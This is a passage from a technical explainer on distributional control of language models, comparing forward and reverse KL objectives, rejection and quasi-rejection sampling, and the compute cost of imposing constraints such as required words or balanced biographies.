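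Neither policy came close to its target. A policy that matched either target would solve nearly all of the base model's 173 problems at the first attempt, giving an accuracy above 80%, but both stayed near 61%. The experiment therefore compares the policies after 200 steps of training under each divergence, not the compromises they would eventually reach. Kruszewski and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model.

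### A forward KL towards the starting model

The forward KL can also serve as a penalty in reward training. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual KL(policy‖reference) penalty with KL(reference‖policy), where the reference is the model before training. The penalty keeps the policy from losing abilities the reference had. A separate reward trains the policy to solve more problems, so there is no filtered model for it to match.

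Before training, the reference model attempts each problem eight times. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for the stronger Qwen models) are classed as mastered, and the rest are used for exploration. The policy trains on the reward alone for the exploration problems, and trains only to keep the reference model's answers highly probable for the mastered ones.

Li and colleagues keep a mastered problem only if one more sampled answer is correct, and they train on that answer. In practice, the penalty amounts to fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to easy problems. Those solutions are approximately samples from the filtered model only for problems where filtering removes very little.

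They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries for the Bird benchmark. They then tested it on Bird, Spider (another SQL benchmark) and six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In the "one try" column, the model always chose the most probable token. The mathematics column averages results for 8 to 64 tries.

| Training | Bird, one try | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 16 tries | Mathematics |
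|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward-KL penalty | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon penalty | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the direction of the KL made practically no difference. On mathematics, which the SQL training didn't cover, the forward KL preserved the model's ability while the reverse KL did worse than no penalty at all. The results were similar when Llama was trained on mathematics. But every method raised the average coverage of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO and to 70.4% with the forward KL, so reward training doesn't always reduce coverage.

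The forward-KL and reverse-KL runs probably differ in more than the direction of the KL. Li and colleagues present separating mastered from unmastered problems as part of their own method, so the reverse-KL runs probably applied the penalty to all problems. The forward-KL runs also rehearsed a fixed set of correct answers, which may help a model remember them whichever divergence is used. Applying a reverse-KL penalty only to the mastered problems would have been a fairer test.

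Another experiment varied how many training problems the Jensen–Shannon penalty covered. When it covered all 8,958, coverage on Bird with 16 tries rose to 76.6%, slightly above the original model, but accuracy on one try fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. When it covered only the 692 problems that the model had solved eight times out of eight, coverage was 73.5% and accuracy on one try was 61.4%. Applying the penalty to about 8% of the problems was enough to recover most of the coverage that GRPO had lost.

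(Li and colleagues also tried α-divergences. Their α runs the other way, so that larger values are closer to the forward KL.)

### Is the reverse KL to blame for lost variety?

Kruszewski and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* all name the reverse KL as a main cause of the variety that reasoning models lose in training, but their own results support a weaker claim. The GRPO run that lost 11 Lean problems had β = 0, so it wasn't minimising a reverse KL to any distribution. When Kruszewski and colleagues added a strong penalty, which made training minimise the reverse KL to a definite target, coverage returned to the base model's level. On Bird, too, reward training kept more coverage with a reverse-KL penalty than without one.

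The absence of a penalty is a simpler explanation for these cases. The reward alone doesn't favour variety among correct answers, and updates reinforce whichever correct answers the policy happens to sample, so it samples them more often. A very weak penalty does little to prevent this.

Li and colleagues list other explanations from earlier work, including entropy that falls too fast, training that rewards success on a single attempt when the model will get many, and unsuitable training settings. Remedies based on these explanations can work about as well as changing the divergence. In the Lean experiments, GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs reached 67.7% accuracy and solved 172 problems, nearly the same as α-DPG with α = 0.9. Training directly for success over many attempts kept coverage at 87.5%, although accuracy barely rose above the base model's.

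The sentiment experiment by Go and colleagues is better evidence against the reverse KL, because it used the same model and target for all four divergences and only the policy trained with the reverse KL lost much entropy. But their test with a target the policy could match suggests that such a loss can be temporary. It may last only when the policy can't match the target or training ends too soon.

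Kruszewski and colleagues leave for future work an experiment that would help to separate these causes. Training would start with a low α and raise it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained with a high α throughout, the path of training would explain the loss of variety. If both models ended with the same coverage, the loss would come from the best compromise the network can reach under a high α. The warm start in Dymetman's small model favours the training path as the explanation, but that model's policy covers only 27 sequences, so it is weak evidence about a theorem prover.

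## Why trained models miss the constraints, and ways to close the gap

Khalifa and colleagues ran six experiments on the GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. One constrained only the share of women, and another set the shares of four professions. The other four each required all biographies to be about people in the same profession and half to be about women.

| Constraints | Property | Wanted | Before | After |
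|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Sports, half women | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Art, half women | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
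| Business, half women | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Science, half women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

(These figures come from their table of results. In their text, Khalifa and colleagues give 35.6% women for the first experiment and 20.3% science for the second.)

Every share moved toward its goal but did not reach it. The policy fell further short for required professions that were rarer at the start, from sports at 92.9% down to science at 74.7%.

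These gaps look smaller in forward KL, which training minimises, than in percentage points. A policy with 36.7% women that otherwise matched the target distribution would be only 0.04 nats from the 50% target, while the starting model is 0.65 nats away. It would have removed 94% of the divergence, so the objective gives little weight to the last 13 percentage points.

### Errors in the target

A policy can miss a constraint because its target does. The loose stopping rule for the coefficients would have accepted a target with only 40% women, but later evidence suggests that the actual errors were small. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) used the same procedure to fit a target for biographies of scientists, half of them women. They then sampled from it almost exactly, with a method explained below. Of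 the resulting texts, 99.8% were about scientists and 49.5% were about women.

In the same study, the policy Khalifa and colleagues had trained for this constraint produced 69.0% scientists and 27.3% women. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore arose in training. However, Eikema and colleagues found slight errors in the targets for some other constraints, and they may have fitted their coefficients more strictly than Khalifa and colleagues did.

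### Unfinished training and scarce data

In the experiments on pointwise constraints, Khalifa and colleagues stopped training after 30,000 steps. The satisfaction rate was still rising, so more training would presumably have closed part of the gap.

In the supervised test described earlier, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on its own texts that contained "amazing". When validation loss was lowest, 56% of the model's output contained the word. Khalifa and colleagues took this as a hint that some constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the original model.

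The test can't distinguish a limit of the network from a shortage of data, because a model trained on about 4,100 texts may overfit long before it reaches the network's limit. A later experiment suggests that the shortage of data is the problem. Kim and colleagues imposed the same constraint on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, and compared fine-tuning on filtered texts with DPG. Both methods minimise the same forward KL and had the same budget of 800,000 samples. Only about 1,800 of the base model's samples would contain the word. Fine-tuning on them reached a plateau, while DPG kept improving and ended closer to the target. If the network had been the limit, DPG would have stopped at the same plateau.

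A rough calculation shows why the policy has to learn to take into account whether it has already written the required word. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write "amazing" at any of 40 positions and almost never writes it twice. If a policy can only learn to use the word more often, regardless of what it has already written, minimizing the forward KL gives the word a probability of 1/40 at each position, which matches the target's average. The policy then includes the word in 1 − (39/40)^40 ≈ 64% of its texts, and repeats it in some of them.

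A policy that stops using the word after the first time, but ignores how much room is left, does best when it gives the word a probability of 1/20.5, and reaches about 86%. To reach 100%, a policy must make the word more probable as the end approaches and certain at the last position if it hasn't appeared yet.

In the published results for GPT-2 and "amazing", the supervised test reached 56% and DPG with a baseline reached 69%. Both are near the simplest policy's 64%, but this doesn't prove that GPT-2 learned that strategy. A transformer can use the current position and all the earlier tokens, so it can represent the better strategies, unlike the policy in Dymetman's example with 27 sequences.

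### The missing number at each token

For most constraints, the policy needs more than a count of the remaining positions. Let v(t) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the partial text t, ends up with a valid text. The filtered model then chooses its next token w with probability

p(w | t) = a(w | t) · v(t followed by w) / v(t).

The filtered model thus shifts probability toward tokens that keep a valid ending likely. In the earlier example that bans "bad", v is 0.1 after "The weather was" and 0.9 after "The food was", so probability shifts toward the second opening.

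The base model computes a(w | t) in one pass, but v(t) is a sum over every possible continuation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that computing even the probability that a text ends in "love" requires such a sum. A trained policy has to estimate v(t) in one pass through its network.

v is easy to compute for some constraints and models. If every text must begin with certain words, the developer can put those words in front and let the base model continue. In an n-gram model, the next word depends only on the last few words, so a program can calculate exactly how likely a given word is to appear later.

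At the other extreme, Khalifa and colleagues imagine a constraint that uses a hash function to turn each text into a practically unpredictable number, then accepts about half of all texts based on that number. The filtered model is only 0.69 nats from the base model, but training would achieve almost nothing because a partial text can't be used to predict whether the finished text will pass. Generating texts and discarding those that fail would take only about two attempts per accepted text.

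The word "vampire" is the reverse case. It appears on average only once in about 11,000 texts from GPT-2, but a policy can learn to use it much more often. The rarity of valid texts is therefore a separate difficulty from how hard they are to anticipate.

### Constraints that no efficient next-token model can match

Computer scientists have proved that v can be hard to compute even when checking a finished text is easy. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Each document states a large number m and then completes the sentence "The prime factors of m are". A program can write such documents quickly by choosing two primes and multiplying them to get m. A model that writes from left to right must produce m before the factors. If it could sample the next tokens correctly after any m, it could factor large numbers, and no efficient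 way to do that on ordinary computers is publicly known.

Kim and colleagues prove a general result for filtered models, assuming that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. They consider a base model that can write any logical formula followed by any assignment of true and false to its variables. A text satisfies the constraint if the assignment makes the formula true, which a program can check quickly.

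The filtered model can then begin only with formulas that have a solution. If an efficient next-token model had exactly the same distribution, we could decide whether a formula has a solution by computing the probability that this model begins with the formula. The probability is positive if a solution exists and zero otherwise. Computing it takes one efficient step per token, so we could decide every formula efficiently, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

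This proof depends on the difference between zero and a positive number. As explained earlier, an ordinary network can't match a filtered model exactly, so it is more informative to ask whether it can come close.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that an autoregressive model can't match some distributions unless its number of parameters grows faster than any power of the text's length. The proof uses a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so the result also covers networks whose parameters took unlimited data and computation to find. Smaller networks can't even get every nonzero next-token probability right to within a fixed factor, such as 2 or 100. This remains true for a distribution that gives every text positive probability, so the obstacle isn't confined to strict filters.

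Both results concern the worst case and texts of growing length. They rule out a training method that works for every checkable constraint, but they don't imply that writing a 40-token biography of a scientist is hard. The shortfalls in the biography experiments have more ordinary explanations, such as too few useful samples.

Lin and colleagues also describe ways around the limit, each with a drawback. An energy-based model can score any text whose validity is quick to check, but it can't generate texts efficiently. A model that writes hidden working before the visible text can handle the prime-number example by choosing the primes in the working and then writing the document. But the probability of the visible text is then a sum over all the workings that could have led to it. DPG needs that probability for its weights, so it couldn't calculate them for the visible text alone.

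### Rejecting invalid texts from a trained model

For a pointwise constraint, a program can guarantee valid output by checking each text and generating another whenever one fails. GUARD, Kim and colleagues' version of this method, first trains a proposal model to approximate the filtered model, then discards the proposal model's invalid texts.

As explained earlier, the forward KL equals log(1/s), where s is the share of the proposal's texts that are valid, plus the divergence between the filtered model and the proposal's distribution over valid texts. Rejection removes the first term from the output's divergence but requires an average of 1/s attempts per accepted text. The second term remains because rejection doesn't change the relative probabilities of valid texts. Training on the forward KL therefore limits both the number of attempts and the remaining distortion.

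Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two constraints that the base models rarely met. In one, Gemma-2B had to use the word "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens. In the other, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories had to continue a sad opening and finish with a sentence that a classifier rated as very positive.

| Constraint | Valid texts, base model | Valid texts, trained proposal | Attempts per valid text, before and after |
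|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 and 2.4 |
| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 and 3.3 |

Users also have to accept a variable wait. With a 41.6% success rate, about one text in 200 takes more than ten attempts.

In the "amazing" task, the accepted texts were 0.63 nats from the filtered model, which means that a text from the filtered model was, on geometric average, about half as probable under GUARD as under the filtered model. Kim and colleagues also tried a sampler that wrote "amazing" as the last token whenever the word hadn't appeared yet. It satisfied the constraint every time but was 6.06 nats from the filtered model, practically as far as the unmodified base model. This is because texts that contain the word earlier keep the tiny probabilities they had under the base model, and nearly all of the added probability goes to texts that end in "amazing".

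Prompting the base model to use the word also produced many valid texts without training. But the word tended to appear near the beginning, and the texts were more alike, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.156, compared with 0.032 for the filtered model and 0.040 for GUARD with DPG.

Prompting still helped to start the training. Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 texts with a prompt, fine-tuned the policy on the valid ones, and then continued training with DPG and no prompt. This gave DPG many valid texts from the first update and produced the best results in both tasks. The DPG updates also corrected most of the distortion from the prompt.

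The guarantee covers only what the checker tests, so a classifier that misjudges endings will let sad ones through. GUARD also does little for distributional constraints. Eikema and colleagues found that 27.3% of the biographies from the trained policy for scientists were about women, and 19.6% were about women scientists. Discarding the 31% that weren't about scientists would therefore raise the share of women only to 28.4%.

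### Quasi-rejection sampling

To correct a share, the program must also reject some texts that no constraint forbids. Suppose 36.7% of a trained policy's biographies are about women, the target is 50%, and the policy is otherwise perfect. If the program keeps every biography of a woman and 58% of the others, the kept texts from each group equal 36.7% of the original output. Half of the accepted texts are then about women, and the program has discarded only 27% of the output.

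This is rejection sampling, a standard method that accepts a text x from the proposal q with probability P(x)/(β·q(x)), where P(x) is the target score. The constant β must be at least the highest ratio P(x)/q(x) over all texts, so that no acceptance probability exceeds 1. The accepted texts then follow the target distribution exactly. For a trained policy, nobody knows the highest ratio, and it may be very large if the policy almost never writes some text that the target contains.

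Eikema and colleagues remove this requirement. Their quasi-rejection sampling accepts a text with probability

min( 1, P(x) / (β·q(x)) )

for any β that the developer chooses. A text whose ratio is above β is always accepted, which still isn't often enough, so the output contains too few such texts. In the example above, the normalised ratio is 0.5/0.367 = 1.36 for biographies of women and 0.5/0.633 = 0.79 for the others. With β = 1.36, the method is exact. With β = 1, it accepts all biographies of women and 79% of the others, so it discards only 13% of the texts but reaches only 42% women.

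A larger β brings the output closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate. The remaining error, measured by total variation distance, is at most the target's total probability for texts with ratios above β. *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-based Models with Divergence Diagnostics* (Eikema et al., 2022) proves this bound and shows how to estimate the error itself from the proposal's samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), a study of ways to select a model's outputs at generation time, uses a similar cap on the weights and measures the target probability that the cap cuts off.

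Like other importance-sampling estimates, these can look too good when the sample misses part of the target. Eikema and colleagues used a million samples for each estimate, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

They tested the method on the scientist biographies, with the trained policy as the proposal.

| Sampler | Scientists | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained policy | 69.0% | 27.3% |
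| Quasi-rejection, 1 text in 10 accepted | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Quasi-rejection, 1 text in 1,000 accepted | 99.8% | 49.5% |

Discarding nine texts out of ten brought both constrained averages close to their required values, but the total variation distance from the target distribution was still 0.27. This means that 27% of the probability would have to move to different texts to match the target.

Ordinary rejection sampling from the starting model is possible here because the model's ratios depend only on the features, so the highest ratio is known. About 0.14% of the starting model's biographies were about women scientists. Keeping all of these and about 8% of the biographies of other scientists gives exact samples from the target and accepts about one text in 360. Quasi-rejection sampling at one in 1,000 needs nearly three times as many attempts, and its samples are only approximate. It is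 more useful at higher acceptance rates, such as one in ten, where it is about 36 times as fast as exact sampling, if the developer can tolerate the remaining error.

For the constraint on women alone, exact sampling from the starting model accepts about one text in seven, so a developer who wanted only a few thousand balanced biographies would have no reason to train a policy. Kim and colleagues also advise sampling instead of training for pointwise constraints that the base model meets often enough.

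A good proposal matters more when the required word is very rare. Eikema and colleagues compared proposals for the constraint that every text contain "Wikileaks", a word that appears in about one in 10,000 of the base model's texts. The proposals were GPT-2 by itself, GPT-2 with each of five prompts (such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:"), and a policy trained with DPG. The trained policy was the best, coming very close to the target distribution at a higher acceptance rate than filtering GPT-2's own texts. Some prompts worked much better than others, so a developer who wants to avoid training has to search for a good one.

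A harder test used quasi-rejection sampling to paraphrase sentences. The proposal samples came from translating each sentence into German and back, and the target was GPT-2 restricted to close paraphrases. Even when the sampler accepted only one text in 100,000, its total variation distance from the target was 0.20 for one sentence and 0.42 for another, though it was near zero for a third. The same setting of β can produce very different errors for different prompts.

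### Markov chain sampling

Khalifa and colleagues suggested Markov chains as another way to close the gap. The simplest kind that can use a trained policy is independent Metropolis–Hastings:

1. Draw a text x from the proposal q.
2. Draw another text x′ from q.
3. Move from x to x′ with probability min( 1, (P(x′)/q(x′)) / (P(x)/q(x)) ), and otherwise stay at x.
4. Repeat from step 2, and return the current text after a chosen number of steps.

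The chain always moves to a proposed text with a higher ratio than the current one, and sometimes to one with a lower ratio. The method needs no β, and if the proposal can produce every text in the target, the distribution of the returned text approaches the target as the number of steps grows.

It is hard to know when to stop a chain. Eikema and colleagues point out that the probability of a chain returning a given text after, say, 50 steps is hard to calculate, so the distance between the chain's output distribution and the target is unknown. Taking several texts from one chain is faster than starting a new chain for each, but successive texts are often identical because the chain keeps its current text after each rejected move.

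Kim and colleagues compared the chain with quasi-rejection sampling on the "amazing" task, deliberately using a poor proposal whose valid texts were about 2 nats from the filtered model. They couldn't compute the chain's divergence over whole texts, so they measured divergence only in the word's position in the text, grouped into ten bins. Quasi-rejection sampling needed 1.36 times as much computation as plain rejection to halve this divergence, and almost 10 times as much to reduce it to a tenth. The chain needed 10 times as much computation as plain rejection to halve it, and 50 times as much to reduce it to a tenth.

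This measure gives only a lower bound on the true divergence, and the result comes from one constraint and one proposal. But the large difference favours quasi-rejection sampling, which also provides an estimate of its error.

Other Markov chains change a few words at a time instead of proposing a whole new text. They don't need a good model of the target, which made them popular before such models were available. Eikema and colleagues found that, with a similar amount of computation, these chains produced much worse texts than the methods with a trained proposal, as measured by constraint satisfaction, fluency and variety.

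### Helper models that look ahead

Rejection methods detect invalid text only after generating it. A helper model can instead estimate v, the probability of a valid ending, at each token. Honghua Zhang and co-workers introduced such a method in 2023, which Kim and colleagues describe in their discussion of related work.

The helper is a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. It moves among a fixed number of hidden states and draws each token from a distribution attached to the current state. Its future output depends only on the current state, so a program can work backwards from the last position and calculate, for every state and position, the probability that a required word will still appear. The number of steps is proportional to the length of the text, whereas calculating this probability with the language model would require a sum over all continuations.

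During generation, the program multiplies the language model's next-token probabilities by the helper's estimates of v and rescales them to add up to 1. If the estimates were exact, this would give the filtered model's probabilities. Even when they are inexact, the output always satisfies the constraint, because the helper gives probability zero to any token that makes a valid ending impossible.

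The developer trains the helper once and can use it for new words without retraining, while GUARD needs a new proposal for each constraint. But a hidden Markov model is much cruder than the language model, so its estimates of v distort the distribution. The method also handles only constraints that a simple machine can track token by token, such as the presence of words from a list. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* explains that a neural classifier doesn't fit because its output for a whole text doesn't break down into contributions from separate tokens. GUARD can use any checker, including such a classifier.

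Kim and colleagues don't compare the two methods experimentally. They note that Zhang and colleagues judged their method by its performance on practical tasks, while GUARD is designed to stay close to the filtered model. The evidence therefore doesn't show which method distorts the base model less.

### Matching averages without a fitted target

Energy-based fine-tuning, introduced in March 2026, trains the model to match feature averages directly. The developer doesn't fit a separate target first, so errors in the target's coefficients can't carry over to the policy. Smith and colleagues' penalty method, described earlier, similarly avoids the coefficients.

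Averages alone don't determine which distribution the model should learn, and without a target distribution the developer has no score P(x) for each text. Quasi-rejection sampling and Markov chains need that score, so they can't correct any gap that remains after training. Filtering still works for a yes-or-no constraint on each text, because it only needs to check whether the text satisfies the constraint.

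## What the method costs to run

Distributional control takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning on existing texts because it has to generate its own texts and calculate each one's probability under more than one model. The extra compute is modest for common features. For rare features, nearly all of the early texts are useless, and generating them can take most of the compute.

### Where the computation goes

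Fitting the coefficients takes little compute. Khalifa and colleagues needed about 48 hours to generate a million texts with GPT-2, so generating the 20,000 texts for the fit would take just under an hour at that speed. This step isn't needed when all the constraints are pointwise.

Training needs far more texts. The program has to generate each text, run the features on it, find its probability under the base model and the proposal, and update the policy. If generating a text takes one unit of arithmetic, scoring it under the base model takes another. The update takes about three, one to compute probabilities and roughly two to compute the gradient. The proposal's probability needs no extra arithmetic if the program records it during generation. The total is about five units, but generation takes more than a fifth of the time because it produces one token at a time.

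Under a pointwise constraint, the program can skip some of this work. An invalid text has weight zero whatever its probability, so the base model doesn't need to score it. The program can discard the text right after the check unless training uses a baseline, in which case the text still affects the update.

The computation needed to check a text for a feature varies widely. Searching for a word takes almost none. For sentiment and clickbait, Khalifa and colleagues used classifiers built on GPT-2 medium, which is about three times the size of the policy, so checking a text took more arithmetic than generating it.

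Measuring progress also requires generating texts. After every ten updates, Khalifa and colleagues generated 2,048 texts to measure variety and another 2,048 to estimate divergences. This added a fifth to the 20,480 texts that distributional control used for those ten updates. The reward methods used only 2,560 texts for training in ten updates, fewer than the 4,096 generated to evaluate them.

KL-adaptive DPG keeps three models in memory: the base model, the proposal and the policy. Each copy of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, takes less than half a gigabyte. A copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The policy needs several times as much again for its gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Memory doesn't have to limit the batch size. Kruszewski and colleagues explain that developers using the *disco* toolkit set the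 number of texts processed at once separately from the number of texts per update, and that the first number affects only the speed.

### How rarity drives the cost

If a share A of the base model's texts is valid, finding a valid one takes 1/A attempts on average. The table applies this formula to four of the words that Khalifa and colleagues required. "Empty" batches contain no valid text.

| Word | Share of GPT-2's texts | Attempts per valid text | Valid texts in a batch of 2,048 | Empty batches of 2,048 | Empty batches of 256 |
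|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "US" | 0.7% | 143 | 14 | almost none | 17% |
| "amazing" | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13% | 77% |
| "restaurant" | 0.06% | 1,667 | 1.2 | 29% | 86% |
| "Wikileaks" | 0.008% | 12,500 | 0.16 | 85% | 98% |

A batch with no valid texts gives a gradient of zero, which happens in more than eight of the first ten updates for "Wikileaks". An iteration of 20,480 texts contains 1.6 valid ones on average, and 19% of iterations contain none. If the first iteration contains none, the estimate of Z is zero, and the program can't compute the test for replacing the proposal because the formula divides by Z.

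As the proposal improves during training, fewer texts have to be sampled to get each valid one. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy needs 1,000 valid texts to double its satisfaction rate, and that the proposal's rate doubles with it. Starting from 0.008%, the first doubling takes 12.5 million sampled texts, the second 6.25 million, and the third about 3 million. Reaching 50% takes about 25 million, half of them for the first doubling. With the base model as a fixed proposal, every doubling would take 12.5 million texts, and the total would be about 158 million.

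The figure of 1,000 is invented, but the first doubling takes half of the texts whatever the figure is, so the prompted warm start that Kim and colleagues used helps a lot. If a prompt made 10% of the first texts valid, raising that share to 50% would take fewer than 20,000 texts on the same assumption.

### Hardware and training time on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues trained each policy on two V100 GPUs, and the longest run took about 72 hours. The texts were 25 tokens long for single-word constraints and 40 tokens for word lists and classifiers.

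Their paper gives the length of training as 30,000 steps in the main text but 3,000 in the appendix on settings. At 2,048 texts per step, that is 61 million or 6 million texts. To generate 61 million texts in 72 hours, the two GPUs would have had to produce about 850,000 an hour while also training on them. That is roughly 40 times the rate at which Khalifa and colleagues sampled their million texts.

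The lower figure is therefore more plausible, though even that requires about 85,000 texts an hour. But at that rate, each of the 27 runs of 10,000 updates in the ablation on adaptive proposals would have taken up to ten days. The published details don't show which figure is right, so the total number of training texts is uncertain by a factor of ten.

Korbak and colleagues report that each run took about five days on the same kind of hardware. A run made 4,500 updates with 512 texts each, which comes to 2.3 million texts, or about 19,000 an hour. With a baseline and small batches, they needed a million texts to get "amazing" into half of the output, which would take a little over two days at that speed. With batches of 2,048, they needed four million, which would take almost nine days.

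### Longer texts make the weights more uneven

These experiments used very short texts, which hides a cost that grows with length. The weight of a text contains the ratio a(x)/q(x) of its probabilities under the base model and the proposal. Each probability is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. If the terms vary independently with standard deviation σ, the variance of the sum over T tokens is T·σ². When the log-weights follow a normal distribution, the effective sample size is then about

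N · exp(−T·σ²).

With σ = 0.2, the formula gives the 20% of N mentioned earlier for 40 tokens, but only 0.03%, or one text in 3,000, for 200 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the share is so small that a single text has nearly all the weight in any practical sample. To keep the share at 20% for texts of 1,024 tokens, the two models would have to agree five times as closely on each token, with σ = 0.04.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real differences between models aren't independent from token to token, and many tokens are so predictable that any two models agree on them. Using the base model as the proposal avoids the problem but gives up the benefit of a proposal that improves. Long texts with rare features therefore take a lot of compute either way.

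### The precision of Z

When the base model is the proposal, the estimate of Z for a pointwise constraint is the share of sampled texts that are valid. Its relative standard error is about one over the square root of the expected number of valid texts. For the "Wikileaks" constraint, with a sample of 20,480 texts, that error is 78%.

A better proposal also improves this estimate. Suppose 10% of the proposal's texts contain "Wikileaks", and those texts have the same relative probabilities as in the target. The relative error then falls to 2% with the same number of texts. If the proposal matches the target exactly, one text is enough.

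When each prompt has its own Z, the number of samples per prompt can become a large part of the cost.

### A seven-billion-parameter theorem prover

In 2025, Kruszewski and colleagues trained their Lean prover on one machine with four A100 GPUs. The run generated 102,400 proofs of at most 1,024 tokens each over 200 steps, one sixtieth of the number of texts in 3,000 updates on GPT-2. But the prover is 60 times as large as GPT-2, and a full-length proof is 25 times as long as a 40-token text, so generating the proofs could take up to 25 times as much arithmetic.

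Checking the proofs used another 28 processors. Kruszewski and colleagues ran the checks asynchronously because the time Lean takes varies greatly from proof to proof.

They estimated Z for each theorem from the four proofs that each step already generated, so they report no extra computation compared with GRPO. They also tried calculating Z beforehand from 128 of the base model's attempts per theorem and found no clear advantage. Doing this for nearly 10,000 training theorems requires about 1.25 million extra proofs, twelve times as many as the training run itself.

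The claim of no extra overhead applies only to computing Z. The target score of a correct proof includes its probability under the base model, so the program has to keep that model available and score every correct proof with it, which GRPO without a KL penalty doesn't require.

Four attempts give a crude estimate, which at the start of training, when the policy is still the base model, can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If all four attempts fail, the estimate is 0, and Kruszewski and colleagues raise any estimate below 0.0001 to that value to avoid dividing by zero. The four failures have equal pseudo-rewards, so the baseline cancels them and the theorem contributes nothing to the update. This happens 4% of the time for a theorem the policy proves in 55% of attempts, and 66% of the time for one it proves in 10%.

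Four attempts per problem were enough for these estimates because the training set contained only solvable problems and the base model already solved the test problems in about 55% of its attempts. A developer with harder problems would waste many more attempts or need more than four per problem.

The saving also depends on the cap on the pseudo-reward. KL-adaptive DPG stores a separate proposal to sample from. Kruszewski and colleagues avoided storing one by sampling from the policy itself, and they used the cap to control the noise.

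Estimating Z from the same four proofs limits the ratio p(x)/π(x) more strictly than the cap of 10 does. As in conditional DPG, when only one attempt is correct, its estimated ratio equals the number of attempts, here 4. No estimated ratio can exceed 4, so the cap never applies. The earlier calculation, in which the cap took effect for theorems that the base model solves less than once in 11 attempts, holds only when Z is accurate, as with the 128 attempts. With four attempts, a single correct proof gets the same weight whether its true ratio is 4 or 100. This keeps training stable but weakens the correction for rare proofs.

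### Paying once or paying for every text

Rejection sampling from the base model costs nothing in advance but wastes attempts on every text. Training pays off once the developer has generated enough texts to recover its cost:

break-even number = c · B / (attempts per text before training − attempts after),

where B is the number of texts used in training and c is the cost of a training text relative to a text that the program only generates. By the count above, c is between 1, if generation accounts for nearly all the cost, and 5, if arithmetic does.

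The table applies the formula to three constraints. The first two use the results of Kim and colleagues, with training budgets of 800,000 and 1.5 million texts. The third requires half of all biographies to be about women. The calculation for it assumes 3,000 updates and a policy that writes 36.7% of its biographies about women but otherwise matches the target. Rejection then corrects the remaining imbalance.

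| Constraint | Attempts before | Attempts after | Training texts | Break-even, c = 1 | Break-even, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "amazing" (Gemma-2B) | 435 | 2.4 | 800,000 | 1,850 | 9,250 |
| Happy ending (GPT-2) | 200 | 3.3 | 1.5 million | 7,600 | 38,000 |
| Half women (GPT-2) | 6.8 | 1.4 | 6.1 million | 1.1 million | 5.7 million |

When the constraint is that texts contain a rare word, training saves more computation than it uses after a few thousand texts, which a deployed system might generate in an hour. When the constraint is the share of women in biographies, reaching that point takes more than a million biographies. A shorter training run would lower that number, but training can never save more than about six attempts per biography.

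Both methods have to check every text they generate. When checking takes far more resources than everything else, a training text takes about as many resources as any other, which brings the true figure closer to the c = 1 column. The calculation leaves out failed runs and the search for good settings. Including them would raise the break-even number.

The comparison also treats the two outputs as equally good, although only rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples from the target. On the other hand, a user waiting for a reply may not accept the delay of 435 attempts, even if they cost little. Kim and colleagues focus on the computation used in generation for a similar reason, since it continues after deployment.

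Each new constraint needs its own training run. A company that requires the same disclaimer for years can spread the cost of one run over all that output, but if it changes the wording every week, it has to generate enough outputs to break even within the week.
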